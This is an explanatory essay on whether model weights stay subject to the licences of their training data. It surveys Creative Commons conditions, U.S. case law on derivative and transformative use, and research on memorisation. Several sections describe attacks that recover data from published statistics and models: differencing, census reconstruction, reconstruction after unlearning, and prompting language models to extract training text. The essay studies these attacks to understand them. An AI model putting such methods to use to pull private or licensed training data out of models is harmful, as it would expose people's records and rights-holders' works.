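# Whether Model Weights Remain Bound by the Licence of Their Training Data

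## Data licences, fitted parameters and two meanings of transformation

A data licence permits the use of a collection of text, images, measurements or other records, usually on conditions. Training a machine-learning model on such a collection produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters (usually called weights in neural networks). This file looks nothing like the data, and its owner may want to sell it, publish it or give it away on terms that the licence would not allow for the data. Lawyers, developers and publishers of open data disagree about whether the licence's conditions still apply to the parameters.

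Fitted parameters resemble a statistical average in some respects and a translation in others, and the two comparisons suggest opposite answers about whether the data's licence still applies. A researcher who publishes the average income in a licensed survey does not normally treat that figure as a copy of the survey. A translator needs permission to publish a novel in another language, even though hardly any of the original words remain.

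### What a licence permits, and on what conditions

A licence matters only where some rule would otherwise forbid the act. Three such rules apply to data. Copyright protects original expression, such as the wording of an article. In Europe, the database right protects investment in a database by forbidding others to take substantial parts of it, even if the contents are plain facts. A contract binds a user who has promised the supplier something in exchange for access.

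A 1984 photography licence shows how a licence limits use. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith let the magazine *Vanity Fair* use her portrait of the musician Prince once, as a reference for an illustration. The magazine credited her and paid her $400, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). The magazine needed either a new licence or another legal ground for any further use.

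Suppliers of open data seldom negotiate like this. Many of them pick a standard text from Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation that has published licences for free sharing since 2002. Luth (2024), in *The Use of Wikipedia, Wikimedia, and Open Access Content for Artificial Intelligence*, lists the four elements from which the organisation builds its six licences:

- **Attribution (BY)**, which all six licences contain, obliges the user to credit the source. Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026), a short brief, carries this condition alone. A newspaper could reprint the whole brief and sell the paper, provided it named the two authors and the licence.
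- **Share-alike (SA)** obliges anyone who publishes an adaptation to release it under the same licence. Programmers call a condition of this sort copyleft. Wikipedia's text carries it, so a publisher who reworks a Wikipedia article for a textbook must let readers copy the reworked article in turn.
- **Non-commercial (NC)** limits the permission to uses without commercial gain. The World Economic Forum (2025) puts this condition on its articles, and a publisher could not rely on the licence to sell an anthology of them.
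- **No-derivatives (ND)** lets the user pass the material on only unaltered. The same articles carry this condition too: a charity may repost one free of charge but may not post its own abridgement.

Creative Commons offers a cautious reading of these conditions for developers who want to follow them whether or not the law requires it. Developers could meet the attribution condition by linking to the source of the dataset. Share-alike would put a publicly shared model, or its outputs, under the licence of the original works. Non-commercial would rule out commercial gain at every stage, from copying the data to sharing the trained model. No-derivatives would rule out training on the material.

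The organisation warns that this reading is probably stricter than copyright law or the licences require. On its legal analysis, the attribution, share-alike and no-derivatives conditions apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it, while the non-commercial condition applies to every use that needs copyright permission. A company could therefore train a model on articles under a no-derivatives licence and keep it in-house without breaching the licence, but if the licence were non-commercial, the company would be in breach from the first copy, provided that copy needed permission.

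### How fitting turns data into parameters

Fitting is the procedure that sets a model's parameters. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), explains it with a firm that wants to predict its sales from its spending on advertising. The firm first chooses a general form for the model, here a straight line:

Sales = *a* × Adv + *b*

The parameters *a* and *b* start as guesses, say 2 and 5,000. A computer runs the firm's past advertising figures through the line and compares each prediction with the sales that followed. The error is the average of the squared differences over all *n* past records:

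E(*a*, *b*) = (1/*n*) Σ (Salesᵢ − (*a* × Advᵢ + *b*))²

The computer then changes *a* and *b* to reduce E. In the Office's illustration, the line moves to Sales = 50 × Adv + 7,500. For a month in which the firm spent 100 on advertising and sold 12,400, the starting line predicts 5,200, which is off by 7,200, while the adjusted line predicts 12,500, which is off by 100. After the fitting, the firm can delete its ledgers and still use *a* and *b* to forecast sales for any advertising budget.

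A neural network goes through the same loop with billions of parameters. A short calculation often gives the best values for a straight line directly, but nobody can do that for a neural network, so the weights start as random numbers and the computer adjusts them little by little, using one random batch of examples at a time.

A language model, a network that produces text, needs its training text as numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and gives each token a number. The model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. The Copyright Office uses the example of a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". When the network reaches "There are few", the computer adjusts the weights to make "people" a more probable next word, and it does the same for each later word in the passage.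 Another book in the training data has a sentence that begins "There are few sights sadder", and training on that sentence adjusts the same weights to make "sights" more probable.

Both sides of the dispute over licences can start from how training works. Developers want a model to generalise, meaning to do well on text it was not trained on, and adjusting the weights to fit millions of differing passages pushes them towards patterns that many texts share. Yet each adjustment also makes the exact wording of some training text slightly more probable. Training ends with a fixed list of numbers, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the list holds only general patterns.

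### Copying in order to train, and the finished weights

Asking whether training needs a licence combines two questions that can have different answers, one about making the dataset and one about making the model. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) describe a supply chain that runs from creative works to data files, training datasets, a fitted model, further tuning, deployment and finally the outputs that users see. They argue that copyright has to be analysed stage by stage because different people make different choices at each one. The dataset and model stages matter most for data licences.

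There is little disagreement that preparing a training dataset involves copying. Developers download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and make filtered subsets. The U.S. Copyright Office concludes that these steps "clearly implicate the right of reproduction", the owner's exclusive right to make copies. Training adds more copies when the developer moves the dataset to fast storage and, briefly, as the network processes each batch. Deleting the dataset afterwards does not undo the copying. The copying is lawful if the developer has a licence or a legal excuse.

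The finished weights raise a separate issue. According to the Office, copying them involves the owner's rights only if the model has retained or memorised a substantial amount of protected expression from the work. Memorisation here means that someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of a training item from the model.

Suppose a developer copies a novel to train a model without the right to do so, and the model retains none of the novel's expression. The developer may owe the novelist damages for the copying, but a stranger who later downloads the weights has not copied the novel. Now suppose the developer had the right to make the training copy, and the model can reproduce a whole chapter. Anyone who copies the weights then also copies the chapter, even if they never saw the training data. Many people may copy a model's weights. The Office cites a count of more than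 six million downloads in a month for one version of Meta's Llama 3.

Which of the two questions matters to a developer depends on the type of licence condition. A non-commercial condition matters for the training copies, since it covers any use that needs permission. Attribution, share-alike and no-derivatives conditions matter mostly for the weights, because public sharing triggers them. They also apply to a developer who publishes the dataset itself. A company that trains on Wikipedia therefore faces the share-alike problem in its weights only if it releases them.

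### Three ways for weights to be free of a licence

Weights can fall outside a licence because they contain nothing that the law protects. Copyright covers the expression in a work and leaves facts, ideas and general patterns free. Creative Commons gives the example of *Star Wars*, whose owner can stop a rival version of the film but has no claim over the idea of people fighting in space. If fitting extracts only word frequencies, grammar and facts about the world, nobody needs permission to copy the result. Luth likewise argues that a licence's conditions do not apply to a use that neither reproduces nor adapts the work, because such a use infringes nothing. This argument depends on evidence about the particular model, and it fails for any works the model has memorised. It also applies less widely to databases in Europe, where the law can protect a collection of facts.

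A legal exception can make the licence unnecessary even when someone copies protected material. European Union law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works, within limits, and owners can opt out in many cases. United States law has fair use, under which a court weighs four factors to decide whether unlicensed copying was acceptable. Such exceptions take precedence over the terms of a Creative Commons licence, as Luth notes, so a developer who qualifies for one can ignore the licence for the act that the exception covers. But an exception for making training copies does not necessarily extend to distributing weights that contain a copy.

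If the weights contain protected material and no exception applies, the outcome depends on the wording of the licence, which may not extend to models. A share-alike clause, for instance, covers only what the licence defines as an adaptation. Even if that clause does not apply, the developer is still relying on the licence and must meet its other conditions. If copying the weights needs permission and the licence does not grant it, copying remains prohibited, even if the licence never mentions models. A customer may also have promised a data supplier, by contract, more than copyright law requires.

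Creative Commons thinks that its licence conditions will often not bind AI developers. When it released its primer, Creative Commons (2025) wrote that copyright law often permits AI training, so choosing a stricter licence is a poor way to prevent it. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) is more guarded, stating that the conditions do not apply to training in many cases but might in others. In September 2026 the organisation reviewed its advice on choosing a licence and, in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, left it substantially unchanged. These statements deserve some weight because Creative Commons drafts the licences, but they are mainly about training and settle less about a finished model. The primer treats memorisation as a separate matter that nobody can quantify in the abstract.

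### Changing a work's form and changing its purpose

In United States copyright law, the word "transform" appears in two places, with nearly opposite effects. Saying that training transforms data into weights therefore does not by itself show that the data's licence conditions no longer apply.

One meaning of transformation comes from the definition of a derivative work, a new work based on an existing one. The U.S. Code's *Title 17* lists translations, film versions and abridgements among the examples, and adds "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". Transformation in this sense is a change of form, and someone needs permission for it because the right to prepare derivative works belongs to the owner of the original's copyright.

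The other is transformative use, which courts consider when they decide whether copying was fair. A use is transformative if it has a new purpose or character, and this counts towards excusing the copying. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), warned against confusing the two and gave examples of each.

Translating a novel from English into Swedish replaces almost every word and may demand great skill. But the scenes, characters and plot carry over, and a Swedish reader reads the translation for the same reason that an English reader reads the original. The translation is a derivative work, and its publisher needs the novelist's permission.

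Google scanned more than 20 million books, many of them in copyright, and kept complete digital copies to build a searchable index. A user who searched for a word saw which books contained it and how many times it appeared in each. The court called this purpose highly transformative, because a search result gives the user information about a book and does not replace reading it. Google also displayed short extracts, each normally an eighth of a page. A search showed at most three extracts per book, and one page in ten was permanently hidden. The court held that the scanning, the search function and the extracts were all fair use.

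The translator's case differs from Google's in the purpose of the copying and in whether the public receives a substitute for the original. Judging by the amount of alteration would give the wrong answer in both cases, because the translator needed permission despite changing nearly everything, and Google did not need it even though it copied every word.

The U.S. Supreme Court tightened the distinction in the dispute over Goldsmith's photograph. Andy Warhol, whom *Vanity Fair* had hired, made further portraits from the photograph, and in 2016 his foundation licensed one of them, an orange silkscreen, to a magazine publisher for $10,000. The foundation argued that the silkscreen was transformative because it conveyed a new meaning. The Court considered only the purpose and character of the use, and it disagreed because both images served as portraits of Prince for magazine stories about him.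 It reasoned that if new expression were enough, transformative use would override the owner's right over derivative works, so a transformative use must involve more change than a derivative work requires.

Converting text into numerical model weights therefore does not by itself remove a licence condition. The conversion changes the text's form drastically, but so does translation, and the owner keeps their rights as long as the expression survives the change. An argument from transformative use must address the purpose of a particular act. The Supreme Court noted that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and not for another, so a ruling that excuses copying for training would not automatically excuse every later distribution of the weights.

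Google also used the scanned books to count how often words and phrases appeared in print over the centuries, which makes it possible to trace changes such as the shift from "the United States are" to "the United States is". These counts are closer to the average income in a survey. Google had to copy the books to make the counts, and it needed the fair use defence for that copying. But the counts themselves reproduce no author's prose, and the Second Circuit held that an author's rights over derivative works do not include an exclusive right to supply this sort of information about a book.

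## What different kinds of fitted parameters keep from the data

What a fitted model keeps from its training data depends largely on how many parameters it has and how many records contribute to each one. Some models resemble Google's word counts, from which nobody can recover a novel, while others amount to a list of the training records with a formula attached.

### Averages

If a teacher publishes only the average mark of a class of 25, say 60, readers can work out that the marks add up to 1,500, but not what any pupil scored. Every pupil may have scored 60, or 15 may have scored 100 and the other ten zero.

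A second average can change that. Suppose one pupil leaves and the teacher announces that the remaining 24 average 59. The marks used to add up to 25 × 60 = 1,500 and now add up to 24 × 59 = 1,416, so the missing pupil scored 84. This trick is called differencing. The general formula appears in OpenDP's *Differencing Attack*, a tutorial from a project that builds privacy software:

missing value = *n* × (average of all *n*) − (*n* − 1) × (average of the others)

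The tutorial applies the formula to a public sample of Californian incomes and recovers the first person's income exactly. It also warns that an attacker could disguise the request for the second average by using a harmless-looking filter that happens to leave out just one person. Differencing needs precise figures. If the teacher had rounded both averages to whole marks, the calculation would only narrow the missing mark to between about 60 and 100.

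Large numbers of summary statistics can reveal individual records even when the group's membership doesn't change. The U.S. Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census, nearly 500 for each person counted. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) took 34 of the 180 sets of tables and searched for individual records that would produce exactly the published counts. Each record gave a person's block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity. In 70% of census blocks, home to 97 million people, they could verify from published data alone that they had rebuilt every record perfectly. The records came from a file in which the Bureau had already swapped some households between places to protect confidentiality.

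How much of the data can be recovered depends on the tables. *Generate-then-Verify* (2025) tested the same approach on household data from that census and could not rebuild any block uniquely, although a different method recovered many individual households with certainty. Publishing one average from a licensed survey therefore passes on none of its records, but publishing hundreds of detailed tables may pass on much of the survey.

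### Lines and curves

A straight line fitted to 100 points has just two parameters. These depend on the points only through a few totals, such as the sum of the heights, and infinitely many sets of 100 points share those totals. The line therefore shows the trend, but the individual points cannot be recovered from it.

A curve with as many coefficients as data points can preserve the data exactly. Suppose a shop sells 2, 3 and 10 bicycles in months 1, 2 and 3. The best straight line is 4*x* − 3, where *x* is the month, and it gives 1, 5 and 9, all of which are wrong. The curve 3*x*² − 8*x* + 7 has three coefficients for three points, and it gives 2, 3 and 10. The coefficients 3, −8 and 7 are not the sales figures, but anyone who puts a month into the formula gets that month's exact figure.

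The same holds for 100 points and a polynomial with 100 coefficients, as long as no two points share the same *x*. Each point gives one equation, and the 100 equations determine the 100 coefficients. Mathematicians call this interpolation. The coefficients leave out only the list of *x* values, which is needed to tell the data from the other points on the curve. If the *x* values are the months from 1 to 100, anybody can supply them and recover the whole sales ledger from the coefficients.

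Even a plain linear model can give away a record if its owner publishes two versions. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, first confirmed that a single linear model leaks little: a standard test for whether a given person was in the training data did hardly better than guessing. They then removed one record, fitted the model again and compared the coefficients before (β⁺) and after (β⁻). The two sets are related by

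*C*(β⁺ − β⁻) = α*x*

where *x* is the deleted record, *C* describes how the inputs vary together and α is a single number. An attacker can estimate *C* from public data of the same kind. One entry in each record is always 1, which reveals α, and the rest of the record follows. The attack recovered deleted records almost perfectly from linear regressions, and it also produced recognisable versions of deleted pictures from simple image classifiers. A developer who deletes someone's record on request, and has published the model both before and after, may thereby have published the record.

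### Tables of word sequences

Before neural networks became standard, a language model was often a table of counts. Fitting it meant counting how often each word followed the word or words before it. The amount of text that can be recovered from such a table depends on the length of the sequences counted.

A count of the words in "the judge read the letter aloud" records "the" twice and the other four words once. The words can be put in 360 different orders that all give the same count, including "the letter read the judge aloud". A table of the sentence's three-word sequences gives only one next word for each pair, so "the judge" can only be followed by "read". Anyone who has the table and the first two words can reconstruct the sentence. A whole book can be reconstructed in the same way if the sequences are long enough that each has only one possible next word. With shorter sequences, the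 reader often has to choose between several next words, because a pair such as "of the" has hundreds of them.

A text can sometimes be reconstructed even when a word has more than one possible next word. In a table of word pairs for the same sentence, "the" is followed by both "judge" and "letter". But the text must use every pair exactly as often as the table counts it, and starting with "the letter aloud" would leave three pairs unused, so only the original order works. Gallé and Tealdi (2015), in *Reconstructing Textual Documents from n-grams*, turned this reasoning into a general method. They look for the longest stretches of text that appear in every reconstruction that matches the counts, since those stretches must have been in the original documents. Gallé also describes a defence, adding a small number of made-up sequences at random. This prevents faithful reconstruction, but the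 table still works as a language model.

Comparing a model's tables before and after a deletion can reveal the deleted data, just as comparing averages can. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) queried a model of three-word sequences before and after one text was deleted, and recovered 97% of the deleted sequence in the correct order. The order could not be recovered from a model of single words, because that model doesn't store word order.

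Leaving out rare sequences removes most of the danger that a table of word sequences will preserve its source text. Google released a table of sequences of up to five words, drawn from about a trillion words of web text. *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses with Structured and Web-based Language Models* (2021) reports that the table included only sequences that occurred at least 40 times. Sequences found only in a sentence on one obscure page were therefore left out, though much of a widely copied speech could still be present as overlapping sequences.

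Libraries already rely on these differences when they publish data about books still in copyright. HathiTrust Research Center's *Extracted Features* (2020) covers 17.1 million digitised volumes page by page, including 10.6 million files from in-copyright volumes, and the centre offers it to everyone under a Creative Commons attribution licence. When HathiTrust released an earlier and much smaller version, it stated that the features were not sufficient to reconstruct the text. It scrutinises longer sequences more closely, and its *Non-Consumptive Use Policy* lets researchers take counts of them out of its secure system only in a form that nobody could easily turn back into a substantial portion of a volume. *Reconstructing Shuffled Text* (Du, Ackerschewski and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this practice. It reports poor results from attempts to restore the order of shuffled text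 and describes them as good news for the use of in-copyright works.

### Models that store examples

Some models store their training data directly. A nearest-neighbour model that identifies birds keeps all its labelled photographs, compares each new photograph with them and returns the label of the closest match. Fitting such a model means saving the data. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) call the model a description of the dataset in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* Anyone who publishes the model also publishes the photographs, and calling it a "model" is no reason to treat the photographs' licence differently.

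A support vector machine keeps some of its training examples. It separates two classes with a boundary placed to leave the widest possible gap between them. Only the examples at the edge of the gap, or on the wrong side of it, affect where the boundary runs. The finished model stores these examples, called support vectors, unchanged and discards the others. In *Truth Serum* (2022), support vector machines trained on 2,000 small pictures of two kinds of clothing kept an average of 121 pictures when the boundary was straight and 176 when it could curve. Anyone with the model file could extract those pictures. If the boundary is straight, the developer can prevent this by combining the support vectors into one weight for each feature and deleting the pictures.

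The file keeps copies of the support vectors, which are borderline cases such as a tunic that could pass for a dress, but not of a typical T-shirt. If each of the 2,000 pictures had a different photographer, about 120 photographers could find their own picture in the file.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. According to its *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?*, a company that buys a model of either kind receives some of the training data without attacking the model, and the seller should treat the sale as a transfer of personal data. ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* adds that the software may have a built-in function for listing the stored examples, and that erasing one may require retraining the model. This guidance concerns privacy and does not settle any copyright question, but its description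 of what the file contains is equally relevant to copyright.

### Neural networks

A neural network may resemble the 100-coefficient curve, even though it does not store examples where a user could look them up, because many networks have more weights than training examples and can fit every example individually.

Image classifiers often memorise labels from their training data. Feldman (2019) observes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that they typically label 95–100% of their training pictures correctly, but often only 50–80% of new ones. In one experiment that the paper cites, researchers gave random labels to the photographs in ImageNet, a large standard collection, and the network still learned more than 90% of them. Random labels follow no pattern, so the network could only get them right by storing them one by one. This shows that the network stored the labels, but not that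 it stored the photographs, because a network can link the word "heron" to a particular photograph without holding enough detail to redraw it.

Large language models have far less room relative to their data. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) compares the two sizes for the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, which Meta trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. At 17 bits per token, the training text takes up 255 trillion bits. The weights, at 16 bits each, take up about 1.1 trillion, so the text is about 230 times larger. Text compresses well, which narrows the gap, but the weights are still far too small to hold all of it word for word.

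Training gives some texts more of this limited room than others. A web collection may contain a popular passage thousands of times, and developers may train on the same data more than once. Each repetition pushes the weights towards the same next words. With ordinary prose, other texts that begin the same way but continue differently push the weights towards other words, as the sentence about sad sights did with the opening from *Pride and Prejudice*. Fewer texts counteract an unusual sentence in this way, because few others begin as it does.

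Franceschelli and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that the linguist Noam Chomsky made up in 1957, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It is grammatical but makes no sense, so a model that had learned only how English works should give each next word a low probability. After "Colorless", Llama 3 gave "green" a probability of 0.2, against 0.003 for "red" or "blue", and it gave each of the remaining words more than 0.9. The researchers conclude that the model has memorised the quotation. That is convincing for a famous five-word sentence, but finding out how many long passages a model holds requires larger measurements.

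They describe the weights as a compressed version of the training data and the prompt as the key that unpacks it. The prompt has the same role as the month in the bicycle example. They acknowledge that the comparison with an ordinary compressed file is imperfect, because some items come back almost exactly and others are too damaged to recognise.

### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

Feldman argues that, for many kinds of data, a model cannot reach the best possible accuracy without memorisation, so memorisation is not always a defect that better training would remove.

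The argument needs a definition. Feldman measures how far a model has memorised the label of a training example by comparing two probabilities:

memorisation = P(correct label after training with the example) − P(correct label after training without it)

Feldman's memorisation score is near 0 if a model labels a photograph correctly whether or not that photograph was in its training data, because the model has learned from other photographs. The score is near 1 if the model succeeds only when the photograph was in the training data. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when its score is above some fixed level, such as 0.5.

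Suppose a large set of bird photographs has hundreds of ducks seen from the side, plus many rare species and odd poses that appear once each. One picture shows a green parrot walking on the ground. It may belong to a rare group that will keep turning up, about once in every *n* new pictures if the training set has *n*. In that case, learning its label will help with all the later pictures from that group. Or it may be an outlier that will practically never recur, and learning its label is useless. A training method can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so to do well on the rare groups it has to fit the outliers too.

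This matters for accuracy only if rare groups make up a sizeable share of the data. Feldman works through an example with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their group. A method that fails to fit them gets about 7% more new cases wrong than the best possible method. With ten equally common labels, the best possible method has an error rate of about 15%.

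Experiments on real pictures also suggest that memorisation improves accuracy. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found memorised examples in several standard image collections, and accuracy fell significantly when they removed those examples from the training data. They also found many pairs of odd-looking pictures, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the model needed the first to label the second. Methods that limit memorisation reduce accuracy too. In one comparison, training with differential privacy, which caps the influence of any single record, lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%.

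The benefit of memorisation is uneven. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that models probably memorise nearly all rare examples, including mislabelled ones and others that don't help with any new case. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare items may also help a model handle new combinations of features. Neither finding undermines Feldman's main point, which is a problem for any developer who argues that a well-trained model must have kept only general patterns. But the argument is narrower than it may seem, because it concerns labels, and a licence for photographs usually protects the photographs themselves.

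### Measuring what the parameters contain

To ask how much of the examples themselves is in the parameters, researchers use mutual information. Suppose an observer knows what kind of data went into a model but has not seen the records. The observer's uncertainty about the dataset *D*, written H(*D*), is roughly the number of bits that it would take, on average, to spell the dataset out. After studying the parameters *W*, the observer is left with a smaller uncertainty, H(*D* | *W*). The mutual information is the difference:

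I(*D*; *W*) = H(*D*) − H(*D* | *W*)

The mutual information between the parameters and the dataset *D* is zero if the parameters don't depend on the data. For a nearest-neighbour model it equals H(*D*), because an observer can read the dataset from the parameters. It cannot exceed the size of the parameter file, so a straight line stored as two 32-bit numbers can contain at most 64 bits of information about the 100 points it was fitted to.

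If someone computes *B* from the data and then computes *C* from *B* alone, *C* holds no more information about the data than *B* does (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025, *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*). Rounding or compressing the weights therefore cannot put any training text back into them. The rule also applies to a model's outputs. If a model prints a long, distinctive passage from a novel, and neither the user nor a search tool supplied it, the information must have been in the weights.

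The rule limits how much information about the data can remain after processing, but it doesn't guarantee that any is lost. The curve through the bicycle sales is the product of processing, and it still contains every figure. A developer who points out that training is a long chain of calculations has therefore not yet shown that training lost any information.

Brown and colleagues used mutual information to extend Feldman's argument from labels to whole examples. In one of their problems, each example is a long list of yes/no features and belongs to a group. A few features are fixed by the group, and the rest are random. A single example doesn't show which features are fixed, so a model trained on only one member of a group has to store nearly all of that member's features, including the irrelevant ones, to recognise the next member. Brown and colleagues prove that for such problems every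 training method with close to the best possible accuracy must store a constant fraction of the information in the dataset. For a simplified version of next-word prediction, they prove that the model must store a large subset of the examples almost completely.

These results concern simplified problems, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether they carry over to typical datasets. Even when a model contains information about its training data, extracting it may take an unrealistic amount of computing. Brown and colleagues mostly leave open whether extraction is practical, although simple attacks recovered examples from small networks that they trained on artificial data.

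Models also need to memorise less as similar examples accumulate. Feldman and colleagues show that in one basic problem, with groups of points in bell-shaped clouds, the minimum amount of memorisation is inversely proportional to the number of examples from a group, so ten examples require about a tenth as much as one. In the yes/no problem, the minimum falls much faster, to roughly a quarter of its previous level with each further example. This suggests that a model trained on thousands of similar weather readings can come close to being a summary of them, whereas one trained on a varied archive of essays needs to retain more about particular items.

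Mutual information measures what a model retains from the whole dataset, whereas copyright protects individual works. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 stories, each a million bits long, retains a million bits about them. That total could be a thousandth of every story, which would probably be useless to a reader, or one complete story and nothing of the other 999. At the scale of Llama 3, a novel of 130,000 tokens takes up 2.2 million bits before any compression, about two millionths of the space in the weights. The training text is 230 times larger than the model, so the weights cannot hold a copy of all of it, but they have ample room for a complete copy of any one novel.

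## Measurements of training data held in neural network weights

Researchers usually test what a model has memorised by prompting it with the beginning of a training text and checking whether it continues with the original words, which they call extraction. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper explains that memorisation concerns the weights while extraction concerns the outputs, so a model may have memorised a text that nobody manages to extract. Other researchers estimate how many bits of training data the weights can hold, which does not show whether a model contains any particular text.

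### Early recoveries of text and pictures

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues sampled text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, without a prompt. The output included licences, computer code and other widely copied material from the training data, as Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech recount in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026). In 2023 Carlini and others extracted training data from diffusion models, which generate images. Lemley and Cooper cite both studies in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) as evidence that weights can encode items from the training data.

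*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim et al., 2022) examines the weights of small networks that sort examples into two classes. After long training, only the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes shape the final weights, much as in a support vector machine. Those weights equal a weighted sum of terms, one for each of these examples, so a computer can search for examples that would produce that sum.

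The method has been used only on a small scale. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended it to networks trained on 5,000 examples, five times the earlier maximum, and left more practical kinds of network to future work. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) used images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

Nobody has a comparable method for reading texts out of a large language model's weights. Morris, Yin and colleagues came closest in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025). They took a model's weights before and after a round of extra training and searched public web text for documents that could stand in for the unknown training data. On a task of sorting news stories by topic, a model trained on the chosen documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen text and 88% for the benchmark. The method recovers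 roughly what the model learned from its training data, but not the original documents.

### How many bits a weight can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation by compression. A good prediction makes a text cheaper to write down: a token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten. But a model can also predict a text well because it has learned English, or arithmetic. The researchers therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for the general patterns in the data:

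unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

Suppose the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a line of verse, and the trained model needs only 50. The trained model has memorised 150 bits about that line. For a sum that both models can work out, the difference is close to zero.

The researchers measured the most a model can hold by using data with no general patterns, so that knowing one string does not help predict another. They trained models built like GPT-2, with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on strings of 64 tokens picked at random from a list of 2,048 tokens. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so each string takes 704. Models with enough capacity memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits levelled off at a ceiling roughly proportional to the number of weights. One model with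 6.9 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings.

With 16-bit weights, measured capacity averaged 3.51 bits of data per weight across 16 network shapes. The paper's headline figure is about 3.6. Using 32-bit weights raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not hold data. These figures are lower bounds on the true capacity, because training may not find the best possible weights.

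Other experiments give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) summarises work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the approach of Morris and colleagues with random labels and a different family of networks, and measured 0.78 bits per weight. The capacity of a weight evidently depends on the network, the data and the length of training, and 3.6 bits is at the high end.

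Morris and colleagues then repeated their experiment with real web text, after carefully removing duplicates. While the data fitted within the model's capacity, the model mostly memorised it. Once the data exceeded that capacity, the model began to do better on new text and memorised less of each passage. With very small datasets, a prompt of 32 tokens retrieved the rest of every training passage. With the largest datasets, such prompts retrieved training passages hardly more often than passages the model had never seen, and the researchers attributed all the remaining successes to the text being predictable.

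They found the same decline in a simpler test of whether a passage was in the training data. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the test scored 96 out of 100 on a small dataset and 55 on one nine times larger, where guessing would score 50. They calculate that today's language models train on far too much text for this test to work on an average passage.

This is some of the best evidence for the view that weights resemble a summary. But it concerns average passages in a collection without duplicates, and real collections contain many duplicates.

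### The capacity of a larger model

The figure of 3.6 bits allows a rough calculation for a model with 8 billion weights, the size of a small version of Llama 3:

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

Franceschelli and colleagues estimate that Llama 3's training text takes up about 32 terabytes, so the model could hold about one part in 9,000 of it. Morris and colleagues put the same text at 7 terabytes, which would make the share one part in 2,000.

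A novel compressed to 0.25 megabytes is a tiny item on this scale:

3.6 gigabytes ÷ 0.25 megabytes = 14,400 novels

This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the random-string experiment had 20 million weights and the calculation assumes that the ratio still holds for a model 400 times larger. A useful model also needs its weights for grammar, facts and everything else it has learned, so it could not use them all to store novels. At 0.78 bits per weight, the same model would have room for about 3,100 novels. A publisher whose licensed collection contains a few hundred books therefore cannot conclude from the model's size that the books are absent.

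### Extraction as a probability

Software running a language model normally picks each token at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce an exact copy of training text one time and something new the next. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) proposed reporting the probability of a copy instead of a yes or no.

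The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even if a model gives every correct token a 90% chance, it will produce a particular passage of 50 tokens only about once in 200 attempts, since 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. Now let *p* be the probability of the passage. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The passage therefore appears at least once with probability

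1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the probability of seeing the passage at least once is about 63%. Reaching 95% would take about 300 attempts.

Researchers who have the weights can run the original passage through the network once and multiply the probabilities of each correct token. This gives the probability that the model would generate the passage, so they do not need to make repeated attempts to generate it.

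A matching passage has to be long enough to rule out coincidence. Researchers usually require 50 tokens, about 37 words. Cooper criticises a study that counted any five-word match and reported that models could reproduce up to 90% of a book. A phrase like "two cups on the table" may appear in a model's output because it is ordinary English, and the study's prompts were summaries that could reveal some of the book's wording.

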